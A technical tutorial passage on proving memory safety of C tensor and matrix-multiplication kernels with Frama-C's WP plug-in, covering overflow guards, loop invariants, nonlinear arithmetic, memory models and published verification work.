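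Baudin and colleagues' manual shows WP's report for a function that swaps two integers through pointers. The first contract has two postconditions and no precondition. Without RTE, WP lists four goals: the two postconditions, termination, and a check that the function does not exit the program. It proves all four and prints "100%", although the contract doesn't require the pointers to be valid. The second run uses `-wp-rte` and adds to the contract a precondition that both pointers are valid and a list of the memory that the function may change. WP now lists ten goals, four of them for memory accesses, and again proves 100%. It needs Alt-Ergo for only three of the ten.

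The percentage is the share of generated goals that WP proved, so its usefulness depends on which goals were generated. The warnings above it indicate some of the checks that were left out. Even the second run prints two warnings, because WP skips RTE's checks on pointer alignment and on calls through function pointers.

Frama-C distinguishes a property that is valid from one that is valid only if some other, unproved property holds. It could mark a postcondition that `nbytes` returns the true size as only conditionally valid, because the postcondition follows from the downcast assertions, one of which is false.

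### A guard that makes the obligations provable

The repair has to detect the overflow before it happens. Testing whether `total + (n1 - 1u) * s1` exceeds 65,535 would work here only because C calculates in 32 bits. With a 64-bit `size_t` the test itself would wrap around. A division avoids the problem:

```c
/*@ requires elt >= 1 && n0 >= 1 && n1 >= 1;
    requires s0 >= 1 && s1 >= 1;
    assigns  \nothing;
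    ensures  \result == 0 ||
             \result == elt + (n0 - 1) * s0 + (n1 - 1) * s1; */
size16 nbytes(size16 elt, size16 n0, size16 n1,
              size16 s0, size16 s1)
{
    size16 total = elt;
    if (n0 - 1u > (65535u - total) / s0) return 0;
    total = total + (n0 - 1u) * s0;
    if (n1 - 1u > (65535u - total) / s1) return 0;
    total = total + (n1 - 1u) * s1;
    return total;
}
```

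A return value of 0 can safely signal failure, because every real tensor under this precondition has at least one byte. In the example, the first test compares 15 with 65,531 / 4, which C rounds down to 16,382, and the function continues with a total of 64. The second test compares 1024 with (65,535 − 64) / 64, which rounds down to 1022, so the function rejects the tensor.

The guard also adds obligations. Each divisor must be non-zero, which follows from the precondition. With the overflow option on, `n0 - 1u`, `n1 - 1u` and `65535u - total` must not go below zero. This follows from the precondition for the first two and from the type of `total` for the third.

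The obligation for the second cast, which was false before, now has one more condition:

if n1 − 1 ≤ ⌊(65,535 − total₁) / s1⌋, then total₁ + (n1 − 1)·s1 ≤ 65,535.

Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The conclusion always follows from the condition. Since s1 is positive, multiplying both sides of the condition by s1 gives (n1 − 1)·s1 ≤ s1·⌊(65,535 − total₁) / s1⌋. The right-hand side is at most 65,535 − total₁ because rounding down never increases the quotient. So (n1 − 1)·s1 ≤ 65,535 − total₁, and adding total₁ to both sides gives the conclusion. The proof for the first cast is the same, with elt in place of total₁.

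The guard also doesn't reject any tensor that would fit. Because n1 − 1 is a whole number, if it is greater than the rounded quotient, it is also greater than the exact quotient, so the true size is over 65,535 bytes. In the example, the function accepts an extent of 1023, which gives 65,472 bytes, and rejects an extent of 1024, which gives 65,536.

The postcondition is weaker than this, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it and be safe but useless. Adding a clause that a result of 0 implies a true size above 65,535 would rule that out.

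### The same fault at a later write

An engineer who leaves the unsigned checks off may still find the original fault, in another function. The following code takes a block of memory of the computed size and clears the first byte of the tensor's last element:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \valid(\result + (0 .. n - 1)); */
unsigned char *get_block(size16 n);

/*@ requires elt >= 1 && n0 >= 1 && n1 >= 1;
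    requires s0 >= 1 && s1 >= 1; */
void clear_last(size16 elt, size16 n0, size16 n1,
                size16 s0, size16 s1)
{
    size16 n = nbytes(elt, n0, n1, s0, s1);
    unsigned char *p = get_block(n);
    unsigned long last = (n0 - 1ul) * s0 + (n1 - 1ul) * s1;
    p[last] = 0;
}
```

`get_block` is a stub, a function with a contract but no verified body. Its contract guarantees only n usable bytes. For the original, unguarded `nbytes`, the strongest true postcondition is that the result equals the sum modulo 65,536, written in ACSL by putting the cast `(size16)` before the sum.

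RTE checks memory accesses by default, so it inserts `\valid(p + last)` before the write. The resulting obligation is to prove that `last` is less than `n`. In the example, `last` is 65,596 and `n` is 64. The proof fails at a line that contains no mistake, so the engineer has to trace `n` back to the function that computed it.

With the guarded `nbytes`, the obligation still fails if the caller ignores a return value of 0, because a block of no bytes has no valid position. Once the caller adds `if (n == 0) return;`, any `n` that passes the check must be the true size. Then `last` equals n − elt, which is less than n, so the write is safe.

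Suppose instead that another function, perhaps written in assembly, does the writing, and Frama-C sees only its contract. The precondition should state the size as a plain sum:

```c
requires \valid(p + (0 .. elt + (n0 - 1) * s0
                          + (n1 - 1) * s1 - 1));
```

ACSL arithmetic is unbounded, so this precondition requires all 65,600 bytes, and the proof of the caller correctly fails. If the engineer copies the C code's cast into the precondition, it requires only 64 bytes, which the caller has. Every proof then succeeds, even though the unverified function body would write past the end of the buffer. A precondition that requires `n` valid bytes, where `n` is the value `nbytes` returned, has the same problem.

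### Reading a failure

To diagnose a failure, an engineer can start with the option `-wp-status`, which prints each unproved obligation as a list of assumptions followed by the formula to prove. With `-wp-counter-examples`, and a solver that supports it, WP also prints values for which the formula may be false. Baudin and colleagues caution that these values satisfy necessary conditions for a counterexample but may not be one, so the engineer should work out what the C function does with them.

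If the program can receive the values and the function misbehaves on them, the code has a bug. The element size, extents and strides in the worked example expose such a bug in the unguarded `nbytes`, because a model file can contain them. The remedy is to change the code. Adding a precondition that the true size is at most 65,535 would also make the proof succeed, but callers would then have to establish that bound, and a parser cannot do so for a file it has not yet checked.

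A missing precondition looks similar, but the counterexample contains values that no caller should send. Without the clause `s1 >= 1`, the guarded function fails its division check, with s1 = 0 as the counterexample. The engineer can restore the clause or test for zero in the body. The test is better for a function with outside callers, such as `llama_batch_init`.

As with the weak invariant for the column loop, the solver's values may describe a state that the program can never reach. A version of `nbytes` for any number of dimensions would need a loop, and without an invariant for `total`, a solver could propose a tensor with no dimensions, an element size of 4 and a total of 7. An invariant that `total` equals the element size plus the terms added so far rules out this state. For each invariant, WP generates one obligation that it holds on entry to the loop and another that each pass preserves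 it. If the first fails, the invariant is false, but if the second fails, the invariant may be false or just too weak, and the engineer often has to add a fact about another variable.

A weak contract on a called function has the same effect. If `nbytes` had no postcondition, the proof of `clear_last` would fail even if `nbytes` always returned the correct result. If the contract of a function without a body does not list the memory the function may change, Frama-C generates a list from the function's parameters. That list may be wrong, so WP prints a warning, and an engineer should respond by adding the correct list to the contract.

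The remaining case is an obligation that is true but that the solver cannot prove in time. The guarded `nbytes` is a candidate, because its obligations multiply and divide variables by one another, which solvers find hard. A longer limit (`-wp-timeout`) or a second solver may be enough. Otherwise the engineer can supply the steps of the hand proof as assertions, placed just after the second guard:

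```c
//@ assert (n1 - 1) * s1 <= ((65535 - total) / s1) * s1;
//@ assert ((65535 - total) / s1) * s1 <= 65535 - total;
```

Each line is simpler than the original obligation, and the two together imply it. WP has to prove both, so a mistake in either line does no harm as long as the engineer checks that both proofs succeed.

WP also has an editor in which a person can split an obligation into cases or apply a lemma. One of its tactics simplifies products and divisions, but only when the divisor is a constant, so it would help with a stride that is always 4 but not with one held in a variable. For the hardest obligations, the engineer can use the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. If an assertion still can't be proved, another plug-in, E-ACSL, can compile it into a check that runs with the program. Correnson and colleagues describe this as a common complement to proof. The check stops a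 bad input when it arrives, but it slows the program and does not prove that no bad input will arrive.

While working through failures, an engineer can add preconditions until they contradict each other. If one clause requires `s1 >= 64` and a later one `s1 < 64`, no input satisfies the contract, and WP can prove any postcondition. The option `-wp-smoke-tests` checks for this by having the solvers try to prove a false statement from the preconditions. If one succeeds, the contract is contradictory. If none does, the solvers may still have missed a contradiction. A call with ordinary values, such as extents 16 and 1023, is a further test, because WP must then prove that they meet the precondition.

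## Specifying and proving a kernel: matrix multiplication

`nbytes` has no loops or pointers, but a numerical kernel consists mostly of loops that access memory through pointers. Matrix multiplication is a natural kernel to start with because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in language models. The function below multiplies an m by p matrix `a` by a p by n matrix `b` and writes the product to `c`. Each matrix is stored row by row, so the element of `c` in row i and column j is at position i·n + j. The words before the colons are names, which ACSL allows for any clause.

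```c
/*@ requires extents:  m >= 1 && p >= 1 && n >= 1;
    requires fits:     m*p <= INT_MAX && p*n <= INT_MAX
                       && m*n <= INT_MAX;
    requires readable: \valid_read(a + (0 .. m*p - 1))
                       && \valid_read(b + (0 .. p*n - 1));
    requires writable: \valid(c + (0 .. m*n - 1));
    requires apart_a:  \separated(c + (0 .. m*n - 1),
                                  a + (0 .. m*p - 1));
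    requires apart_b:  \separated(c + (0 .. m*n - 1),
                                  b + (0 .. p*n - 1));
    assigns  c[0 .. m*n - 1]; */
void matmul(const float *a, const float *b, float *c,
            int m, int p, int n)
{
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= m;
        loop assigns i, c[0 .. m*n - 1];
        loop variant m - i; */
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
        /*@ loop invariant 0 <= j <= n;
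            loop assigns j, c[0 .. m*n - 1];
            loop variant n - j; */
        for (int j = 0; j < n; j++) {
            float s = 0.0f;
            /*@ loop invariant 0 <= k <= p;
                loop assigns k, s;
                loop variant p - k; */
            for (int k = 0; k < p; k++)
                s += a[i*p + k] * b[k*n + j];
            c[i*n + j] = s;
        }
}
```

`\valid_read` is a weaker form of `\valid` for memory that the program only reads. `\separated` holds if two ranges have no byte in common. A loop variant is an integer that must be non-negative at the start of each iteration and decrease with every iteration, so the loop must end.

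### Leaving out a clause

Without `readable` or `writable`, the proof fails at the line that uses the pointer, because nothing else in the contract specifies how much memory it points to. The two conditions differ, for example, when a program maps a model file into memory as read-only, since the weights then satisfy `\valid_read` but not `\valid`.

Without `extents`, the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ m fails on entry for a negative m, since i starts at 0. The code would still be safe, because the loop would not run. Extents of zero are also safe here, so `>= 0` would be enough for this function. The stricter condition is needed once the matrices have strides.

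Every bounds obligation can still be proved without the separation clauses, because `matmul` never uses a matrix element as an index or a length. Overwriting an input can make the result wrong, but it cannot cause an out-of-bounds access. Suppose `c` is the same memory as `a`, the first row of `a` is (1, 2), and `b` is the matrix that swaps two columns. The correct first row is (2, 1). The function writes 2 over the 1, reads that 2 back for the next element, and ends with (2, 2). Separation becomes a safety condition if the programmer declares the pointers `restrict`, as authors of fast kernels often do. This tells the compiler that the output overlaps nothing else, and an overlap is then undefined behaviour. The contract has no clause separating `a` from `b`, so a caller can still multiply a matrix by itself.

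Without the `assigns` clause, a caller would have to assume that `matmul` may have changed any memory. `loop assigns` likewise lists what a loop may change. WP keeps every fact about variables not listed, so the bounds on m, p and n hold through all three loops. Other verifiers require more repetition. VerCors, for example, does not carry facts across a loop automatically. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a matrix multiplication that VerCors rejected, although every access was in bounds, because the model that wrote it had left out the buffer sizes. The model got the kernel accepted, without changing the code, by adding the sizes and restating them as loop invariants.

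Removing the variants gives up only the proof of termination. The access obligations do not depend on termination, since they cover every access the loop makes, however long it runs. Safety also does not need the upper bounds in the invariants, because the guard already ensures i < m inside the loop. Functional correctness does need them, to prove that i = m when the loop ends and therefore that the function has filled every row.

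That proof also needs stronger invariants on the inner loops. The j loop's `loop assigns` allows it to change any part of `c`, so its invariant must restate that the rows before i are correct. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence in bubble sort, where existing tools found inner-loop invariants that were true but too weak to re-establish the outer loop's invariant.

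### The index bound by hand

The main proof obligation is that the write to `c[i*n + j]` stays within the m·n elements of `c`. This follows from i < m and j < n in three steps.

1. i is a whole number below m, so i ≤ m − 1.
2. n is positive, so multiplying both sides by n gives i·n ≤ m·n − n.
3. j ≤ n − 1, and adding this gives i·n + j ≤ m·n − n + n − 1 = m·n − 1.

The position is also at least 0, because i, n and j are all nonnegative. For m = 3 and n = 4, the largest position is 2·4 + 3 = 11, which is the position of the last of the 12 elements. The same argument applies to the other two accesses, with k < p in place of j < n for `a`, and k and p in place of i and m for `b`.

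A common mistake is to multiply by the wrong extent and write `c[i*m + j]`. For m = 3 and n = 4, the largest index is 2·3 + 3 = 9, which is in bounds, but for m = 4 and n = 3 it is 3·4 + 2 = 14, which is out of bounds. In general, the wrong formula stays in bounds exactly when m = 1 or m ≤ n, and it gives the correct index when m = n. Tests on only square and wide matrices would therefore never cause an out-of-bounds access, so a memory checker would not detect the mistake. Among these tests, comparing the results would reveal it only for wide matrices with more than one row. The proof fails because the contract also allows tall matrices.

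### Why solvers struggle with a product of variables

Step 2 multiplies an inequality by a variable. Solvers have complete methods for linear integer arithmetic, in which variables are only added, compared and multiplied by constants. If n were always 4, the obligation would be 4i + j ≤ 4m − 1, which is linear and easy. With a variable n, the solver has to find that it should multiply i ≤ m − 1 by n and not by j, p or k, and every extra fact in the obligation adds more products to try. No method can remove this difficulty altogether, because no algorithm can decide, for every equation containing such products, whether it has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

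The engineer can help by stating the argument once, as a lemma:

```c
/*@ lemma index_bound:
      \forall integer i, j, m, n;
        0 <= i < m ==> 0 <= j < n ==>
        0 <= i*n + j <= m*n - 1; */
```

WP generates an obligation for the lemma too. This obligation contains only these four variables, so it is easier for a solver to prove than the full obligation, and if the solvers still fail, a person can prove it in Rocq. All three accesses in `matmul` then follow from the lemma, as does any other row-by-row access in the same file. The solver still has to instantiate the lemma with the right values, and an assertion just before the access can help it do so.

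Another aid is a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler ignores. At the start of each pass of the i loop, the engineer can add:

```c
//@ ghost int row = i * n;
//@ assert row + n <= m * n;
```

The assertion contains the one remaining non-linear step, which WP has to prove only once per row. Inside the j loop, adding j ≤ n − 1 to the assertion gives the bound row + j ≤ m·n − 1, with m·n treated as a single unknown.

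Even so, matrix code can require manual work. When a user asked about a matrix program on Frama-C's mailing list, a developer replied with three saved interactive proof scripts, which WP needed to prove the remaining obligations.

### Indices that outgrow an int

The `fits` clause is there because C computes `i*n + j` as an `int`. When m = n = 50,000, the matrix has 2.5 billion elements, more than the largest `int`, 2,147,483,647. At four bytes each, they take 10 gigabytes, which a server can easily hold. The calculation first overflows at row 42,949, column 33,648, where the true position is exactly 2³¹. On common hardware the result would be −2³¹, about 8.6 gigabytes before the start of the buffer.

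Without `fits`, RTE's assertions on the multiplication and the addition are therefore unprovable, and a solver may return values much like these. The clause makes them provable by rejecting large matrices. A better remedy for a general library is to compute positions in 64 bits:

```c
c[(int64_t)i * n + j] = s;
```

Since m and n are still of type `int`, the position is below 2⁶² and fits for all possible extents. Once the other two index expressions have the same cast, the engineer can delete `fits`. The validity clauses need no change, because arithmetic in annotations is unbounded.

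Bindel Group's *CFEM.verif_densemat* covers the dense-matrix functions of a C program for engineering simulations. Its proofs have the same side condition for unsigned indices, that m·n must not exceed the largest unsigned integer. The matrices are stored column by column, and a lemma proves that element (i, j) is at position i + j·m in the array. The functions that read and write single elements have their own proofs, so the proof of a larger routine can use those proofs instead of repeating the index argument.

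### Where the values of the data matter

None of the safety obligations depends on the value of `s`. The write to `c` is in bounds even if `s` is badly rounded, infinite, or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity). By default, Frama-C also adds assertions that each floating-point result is finite. These assertions do not follow from the contract, so they should be turned off with `-warn-special-float none` when proving only memory safety.

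Proving that the results are finite requires limits on the inputs. *LAProof*, a library of machine-checked linear algebra proofs by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, gives such limits for matrix-vector products. In double precision, with up to 10 million elements per row, the result cannot overflow if every input is below about 1.5·10¹⁵¹ in magnitude.

Integer kernels are different because the sum itself can cause undefined behaviour. Quantised models store weights as small integers, often of 8 bits, and a plain C kernel adds up their products in a 32-bit `int`. A product of two 8-bit numbers is at most (−128)·(−128) = 16,384, so 131,072 of them can add up to 2³¹, one more than the largest `int`. The proof therefore needs the extra loop invariant −16,256·k ≤ s ≤ 16,384·k and the precondition p ≤ 131,071, which real models easily satisfy.

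Data also matters when the program uses it as an index. A language model begins by looking up each token's row in a table, so the token id determines which memory the kernel reads. The obligation is the index lemma again, with the id in place of i, and its condition has to come from the contract:

```c
requires \forall integer t; 0 <= t < len ==> 0 <= ids[t] < vocab;
```

The kernel cannot establish this itself, so earlier code must check each id, for example the server if it accepts ids directly in a request. The contract must also require that `ids` and the output do not overlap in memory, because otherwise the kernel could overwrite an id after the check but before using it. Code for sparse matrices, which store only the non-zero elements and their column numbers, has the same structure. In Kellison and colleagues' sparse kernel, the program reads a column number j from memory and then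 reads element j of the vector.

The conversion of a floating-point number to an integer is undefined behaviour in C if the integer type cannot hold the result. Quantisation code performs it constantly, usually after a clamp:

```c
if (x >  127.0f) x =  127.0f;
if (x < -128.0f) x = -128.0f;
int q = (int)x;
y = table[q + 128];
```

The clamp works for ordinary numbers, but every comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN passes both lines unchanged and reaches the conversion. On x86 processors the result is −2³¹, and the last line reads far outside the 256-entry table. On 64-bit ARM processors the result is 0 and the read is in bounds, so a test on a phone could pass while the same program crashes on a server. Writing the second test as `if (!(x > -128.0f))` fixes the code, because the condition is true for NaN.

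Whether WP catches the fault depends on how it represents floating-point numbers. Frade's course slides, *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C*, describe a float model with conversions and rounding, and a real model that treats floating-point operations as exact operations on real numbers. The real model is convenient for functional proofs, but real numbers include no NaN, so the faulty clamp would pass. Code that converts floats to integers therefore needs the float model. A precondition that x is finite could replace the fix, but callers would have difficulty establishing it because the safety contract of `matmul` does not guarantee finite results, and even finite inputs can overflow to infinity during the computation and produce a NaN.

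### Strides and broadcasting

For a strided matrix with row stride rs and column stride cs, the readable range in the contract must extend to the largest position, (m − 1)·rs + (p − 1)·cs. The proof multiplies i ≤ m − 1 by rs and k ≤ p − 1 by cs and adds the results, which requires a new precondition that both strides are non-negative. The extents must also be at least 1, because for m = 0 the formula subtracts rs and gives a range that does not correspond to the matrix.

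The loops need no new invariant if the code recomputes the position i·rs + k·cs each time. Fast kernels usually keep a running position instead and add the stride after each pass, so the proof needs an invariant such as `row == i*rs`, similar to j = 2i for the column loop.

Broadcasting repeats a small tensor to match a larger one without copying it. To add a single row of four numbers to each row of a 3 by 4 matrix, the program treats the row as a 3 by 4 matrix with strides 0 and 1. The largest position is 2·0 + 3·1 = 3, so the general bound covers this case unchanged. If the code extends the shape but leaves the row stride at 4, the largest position is 2·4 + 3 = 11, which is outside the four-element buffer. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, cites empirical studies that list unintended broadcasting among the common failures in deep-learning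 code, along with wrong shapes and type conversions.

Some kernels handle broadcasting by reading row `i % ma`, where `ma` is the small tensor's number of rows. The result is always below `ma`, so the bound is easy to prove, but RTE adds a proof obligation that `ma` is not zero.

A zero row stride in the output is memory-safe in a single thread but useless, because each row overwrites the one before it. A proof of functional correctness has to exclude it by requiring different index pairs to map to different positions.

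### Blocked and packed matrices

Large multiplications run faster if the program works through the matrices in blocks that fit in the processor's cache. The i loop becomes two loops, one over the start of each block and one over the rows inside it:

```c
for (int ii = 0; ii < m; ii += 4)
    for (int i = ii; i < min(ii + 4, m); i++)
```

The outer loop needs the invariant 0 ≤ ii ≤ m + 3 rather than ii ≤ m, because ii can exceed m. For m = 10, it takes the values 0, 4, 8 and then 12. The addition `ii + 4` must also not overflow, which requires m to be at most 2,147,483,644. The `min` keeps row accesses safe, and without it the proof fails for any m that is not a multiple of 4.

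Packing goes further and copies each block into a separate buffer in exactly the order in which the innermost loop will use it. *The Cambrian Explosion* describes this for 8-bit kernels on ARM processors, where the purpose is to let the innermost code read its inputs from consecutive positions (*The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference* (2025)). Suppose the program packs `a` into panels of four rows, stored column by column. The element in row i and column k moves to position

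4·(q·p + k) + r

where q is i divided by 4, rounded down, and r is the remainder. The bound follows from two uses of the index lemma. If there are Q panels, then q < Q and k < p give q·p + k ≤ Q·p − 1. Together with r < 4, this gives a position of at most 4·Q·p − 1.

The buffer therefore needs 4·Q·p elements, which can be more than the matrix has. A matrix with 10 rows and 5 columns needs three panels, or 60 elements, because the last panel has two empty rows. Allocating only 10·5 = 50 elements causes a buffer overflow, because packing moves the last element of the matrix to position 57. The new invariant relates the running position in the buffer to the formula above. The contract of the innermost kernel then describes the packed buffer instead of the original matrix.

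### Vector instructions and the remainder loop

Vector instructions process several elements at once, and the number of elements is rarely a multiple of the vector's width. The matrix-vector kernel in *Bare-Metal Tensor Virtualization* (2026) uses ARM instructions that load four 32-bit numbers at a time. Its main loop starts at j = 0, continues while j ≤ n − 4, and increases j by 4. Each load reads positions j to j + 3, and the loop condition implies j + 3 ≤ n − 1, so the load stays in bounds. For n = 10, the loop runs with j = 0 and j = 4 and stops at j = 8, which leaves two elements for a loop that processes one at a time. The invariant 0 ≤ j ≤ n holds throughout.

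The guard is correct only if n is signed. If n is an unsigned 32-bit number and equals 2, then n − 4 wraps around to 4,294,967,294, the guard is true, and the loop reads far past the end. C allows unsigned wraparound, so with default settings the proof fails at the load rather than at the subtraction. The guard `j + 4 <= n` avoids the problem for short vectors, but the addition could wrap around if n is close to the largest unsigned value.

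Another common form rounds n down to a multiple of 4 beforehand and runs the loop while j is below the rounded number. For n = 10 that number is 8. The guard alone is too weak to prove the load safe, because j = 7 would satisfy it and the load would read position 10, which is out of bounds. The program never reaches j = 7, but to show this the proof needs the extra invariant that j is a multiple of 4. Since the rounded number is also a multiple of 4, j < 8 then implies j ≤ 4.

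WP cannot analyze the inside of a vector instruction, so each one needs a stub whose contract specifies which positions the instruction reads or writes. For a load of four numbers, the precondition is `\valid_read(x + (0 .. 3))`. If the stub's author writes `(0 .. 0)` by mistake, the proof will succeed for a loop that reads three elements past the end of the array.

Vector kernels can also overflow in narrower types. The ARM kernel in *The Cambrian Explosion* multiplies 8-bit numbers into 16-bit results and later adds neighbouring results into 32-bit ones. If two products of −128 × −128 were added in 16 bits, the sum would be 32,768, one above the maximum. The processor's addition is defined to wrap to −32,768, so this is a wrong answer and not a memory error, and only a functional proof would reveal it.

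A functional specification also has to state which orders of addition it allows, because the order can change a floating-point sum. *Bare-Metal Tensor Virtualization* reports that its reordering gave a threefold speedup and worsened a model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by less than 0.1%. Its kernel would not satisfy a specification that required the exact result of the plain loop.

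### Published proofs of linear algebra routines

The most complete published proofs use the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a logic for C programs inside Rocq. Kellison and colleagues used it to verify a C function that multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. The contract resembles the one for `matmul`. It requires readable inputs, a writable output, a number of columns equal to the length of the vector, and dimensions that fit in C's integers. It has no counterpart to `\separated` because VST uses separation logic, in which listing several blocks of memory already means that they do not overlap. Memory that the contract doesn't mention stays unchanged.

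Kellison and colleagues also require every input to be finite, although memory safety does not need this. They do so because the sparse program skips zero elements, while an ordinary multiplication computes 0·y for each of them, which is NaN if y is infinite. One proof shows that the C program carries out a specified floating-point calculation, and a separate theorem bounds the rounding error of that calculation. According to Rocq's package page, LAProof now also covers C programs on dense matrices.

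In *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion*, Appel (2025) verified a C program for the step before the multiplication, which converts an unordered list of entries into the compressed form. The program counts the distinct positions in the list, allocates arrays of exactly that size, then fills them from left to right while adding up duplicates. Its writes are in bounds only if the second pass finds no more distinct positions than the first pass counted. The loop invariant therefore has to state how many distinct positions the program has found so far, which makes it almost as detailed as an invariant for full correctness.

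To find the invariant, Appel left its main relation undefined at first. He wrote down what each assignment in the program required of the relation, then looked for a definition with those properties. The listing is 43 lines long. The definitions and lemmas took 1,571 lines of Rocq, and the proof about the C code took another 412.

The work uncovered five bugs, four of them off by one. The fifth came from a row counter that starts at −1 but has an unsigned type, so it actually holds the largest unsigned integer. The test `r + 1 <= ri` works because r + 1 wraps around to 0, but `r < ri` is false from the start, so the counter would never move and the program would never detect a duplicate. Given a list with duplicates, it would write past the end of arrays that have room only for the distinct positions. Appel writes that he has proved the program correct but never run it.

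Proofs can be much shorter in a logic designed for the purpose. *Mechanised Hypersafety Proofs about Structured Data* (2024) reports 12 lines of proof for a 10-line sparse matrix-vector product and 237 lines for a 31-line product of two sparse vectors. The programs return integers, so the proofs do not need to handle rounding.

The work closest to `matmul` is *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro. (ONNX is a standard format for models.) They used Frama-C and WP to prove the C code of three operators, including matrix multiplication, safe and functionally correct. Their postcondition defines each element of the result with a recursive dot product, and they list the analysis of rounding as future work. The repository for *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* instead contains operators written and proved in Why3,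 with C code generated from them. It keeps the reasoning about row-by-row positions in one shared module, and some of its proofs can be replayed only with manually chosen steps.

The survey *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) lists further proofs for numerical programs from scientific computing, such as an iterative equation solver with its stopping test and a simulation of the wave equation. The C programs of Kellison and colleagues and of Appel process one element at a time, without packing or vector instructions. Bindel Group had specified and proved only a few modules of the dense-matrix project.

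## Code the method handles badly, and the alternatives

`matmul` performs only arithmetic and array accesses, on float arrays that its caller has already allocated. Production code also allocates and frees memory, reads the same bytes as different types, calls functions through pointers and runs several threads. How well a verifier handles such code depends largely on its memory model, which is its mathematical representation of C memory.

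### The typed memory model and pointer casts

WP's standard memory model, Typed, represents memory as global arrays and pointers as indices into them, with separate arrays for basic types such as integers and floats. This keeps proof obligations short. For example, when a sparse kernel writes a float to its output, WP does not have to prove that the integer column numbers are unchanged. *Deductive Verification for Earliest Deadline First Scheduler Implementations* (Kuhse, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses Typed to verify existing schedulers in two small operating systems.

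The separation is justified as long as the program never accesses the same memory as two different types. Some code does this on purpose, which programmers call type punning:

```c
float x = 1.0f;
int *p = (int *)&x;
*p = 0;
//@ assert x == 1.0f;
```

On ordinary hardware `x` is now 0, if the compiler allows this kind of access, which the C standard makes undefined behaviour. By default WP warns about the cast and cannot complete proofs that depend on it. With its Cast option on, WP accepts the cast but models the write as changing only the integer array, not the float array, so it can prove the false assertion. Kuhse and colleagues needed the option because operating systems often use such casts, for example to treat a structure as the smaller structure at its start. Anyone who turns the option on has to check by hand that the program doesn't use two types for the same memory.

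Quantised models depend on casts. A common four-bit format in llama.cpp packs 32 weights into an 18-byte block containing a 16-bit scale and 16 bytes that hold two weights each. The kernel casts the address of an untyped buffer to a pointer to these blocks. For a row of n weights, the precondition should require n/32 readable blocks and also that n is a multiple of 32. Otherwise, because n/32 rounds down, the precondition guarantees only one block for a row of 40 weights, and the kernel reads the last eight weights from a second block that may not exist.

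At the call site, however, only a certain number of bytes are known to be readable, and a memory model might not relate bytes to blocks. Efremov, Mandrykin and Khoroshilov explain this difficulty for their Frama-C plug-in, AstraVer, in *Deductive Verification of Unmodified Linux Kernel Library Functions* (2018). AstraVer derives from an older plug-in, Jessie, and represents a pointer as a block of memory plus an offset counted in elements. If `p` points to an `int`, then `p + 1` and `(char *)p + 1` would have the same representation, although the real addresses are normally three bytes apart. Jessie's designers avoided this contradiction by adding restrictions that rule out many ordinary combinations of casts and pointer arithmetic.

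Efremov and colleagues tested AstraVer on 26 memory and string functions from the Linux kernel. They fully proved 23, but 11 of those needed new annotations that the team had added to the specification language. One such annotation marks a wraparound as intentional. For two more functions, `memset` and `strcmp`, they had to edit the source to make implicit casts explicit.

The remaining function was `memmove`, which copies data between regions that may overlap. It compares the two addresses to decide whether to copy forwards or backwards. C defines this comparison only for pointers into the same block, and AstraVer requires a proof that the pointers meet this condition. Callers may legitimately pass pointers to different blocks, so this obligation cannot be proved. Casting the pointers to integers would make the comparison legal, but AstraVer did not support that cast.

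A memory model can also allow proofs that should fail. The team proved the memory accesses of `strcat`, which joins two strings, without requiring that the combined length fit in C's size type, and concluded that the model ignored pointer overflow. The study is from 2018 and did not use WP, so its success rate is weak evidence about current tools. The trade-off remains, though. A model that treats memory as one array of bytes can represent every cast, but reading one float then combines four array elements, which gives the solver more work.

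Engineers put each cast in a small accessor function, review that function by hand and verify the rest of the program using only the function's contract. For type punning, they can copy the bytes into a variable of the right type with `memcpy`, which C permits. Memory safety rarely depends on the value of a weight, so the accessor's contract can leave the value unspecified.

### Allocation and mapped files

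WP reportedly has no native support for dynamic allocation, so engineers write stubs such as `get_block`. The stub's contract guarantees that the returned block is valid, but not that two calls return different blocks. After two calls, WP cannot prove that a write to one block leaves the other unchanged. The engineer can add a `\separated` clause to the stub's postcondition, but has to name the existing blocks in it.

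Releasing memory is a more serious problem. Suppose the stub for a release function has the contract `assigns \nothing`. In the model, the block is as valid after the call as before it, so WP would accept this use after free:

```c
free_block(p);
p[0] = 0;
```

One remedy is to keep allocation out of the verified code. The program reserves one large buffer at the start and gives each tensor a position in it, as ggml does for most of its tensors. The proof obligations are then statements about integers, namely that each tensor ends within the buffer and that tensors in use at the same time do not overlap.

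llama.cpp normally maps a model file into memory instead of reading it into a buffer. A stub for the mapping function can guarantee that, on success, the whole length is readable and the contents are arbitrary. The proof must then hold for a hostile file. It does not cover another process that shortens the file later, which makes a read past the new end crash the program, or one that changes the header after the parser has checked it. Copying the header into ordinary memory before checking it removes the second danger. The first remains as a written assumption.

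### Function pointers and threads

ggml keeps a table with a dot-product function for each weight type and calls these functions through pointers. WP needs to know which functions a pointer can refer to, and the engineer lists them just before the call:

```c
//@ calls dot_f32, dot_q4;
```

Once the engineer has listed the functions that a pointer may refer to, WP has to prove that the pointer refers to one of them and that the precondition of whichever function is called holds. If someone adds a weight type to the table without updating the list, the proof fails. The approach doesn't work for plug-ins that the program loads at run time, because nobody can list them in advance. For those, the engineer has to write one contract for the interface and assume that every plug-in satisfies it.

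WP assumes that a function runs alone, but some reasoning about threaded kernels is still possible because they use threads in a regular way. A common scheme sets chunk to (rows + threads − 1) / threads, rounded down. Thread t starts at output row chunk·t and stops before row chunk·(t + 1) or after the last row, whichever comes first. With 10 rows and 4 threads, chunk is 3, and the threads take rows 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9. For threads t < u, the ranges cannot overlap because chunk·(t + 1) ≤ chunk·u.

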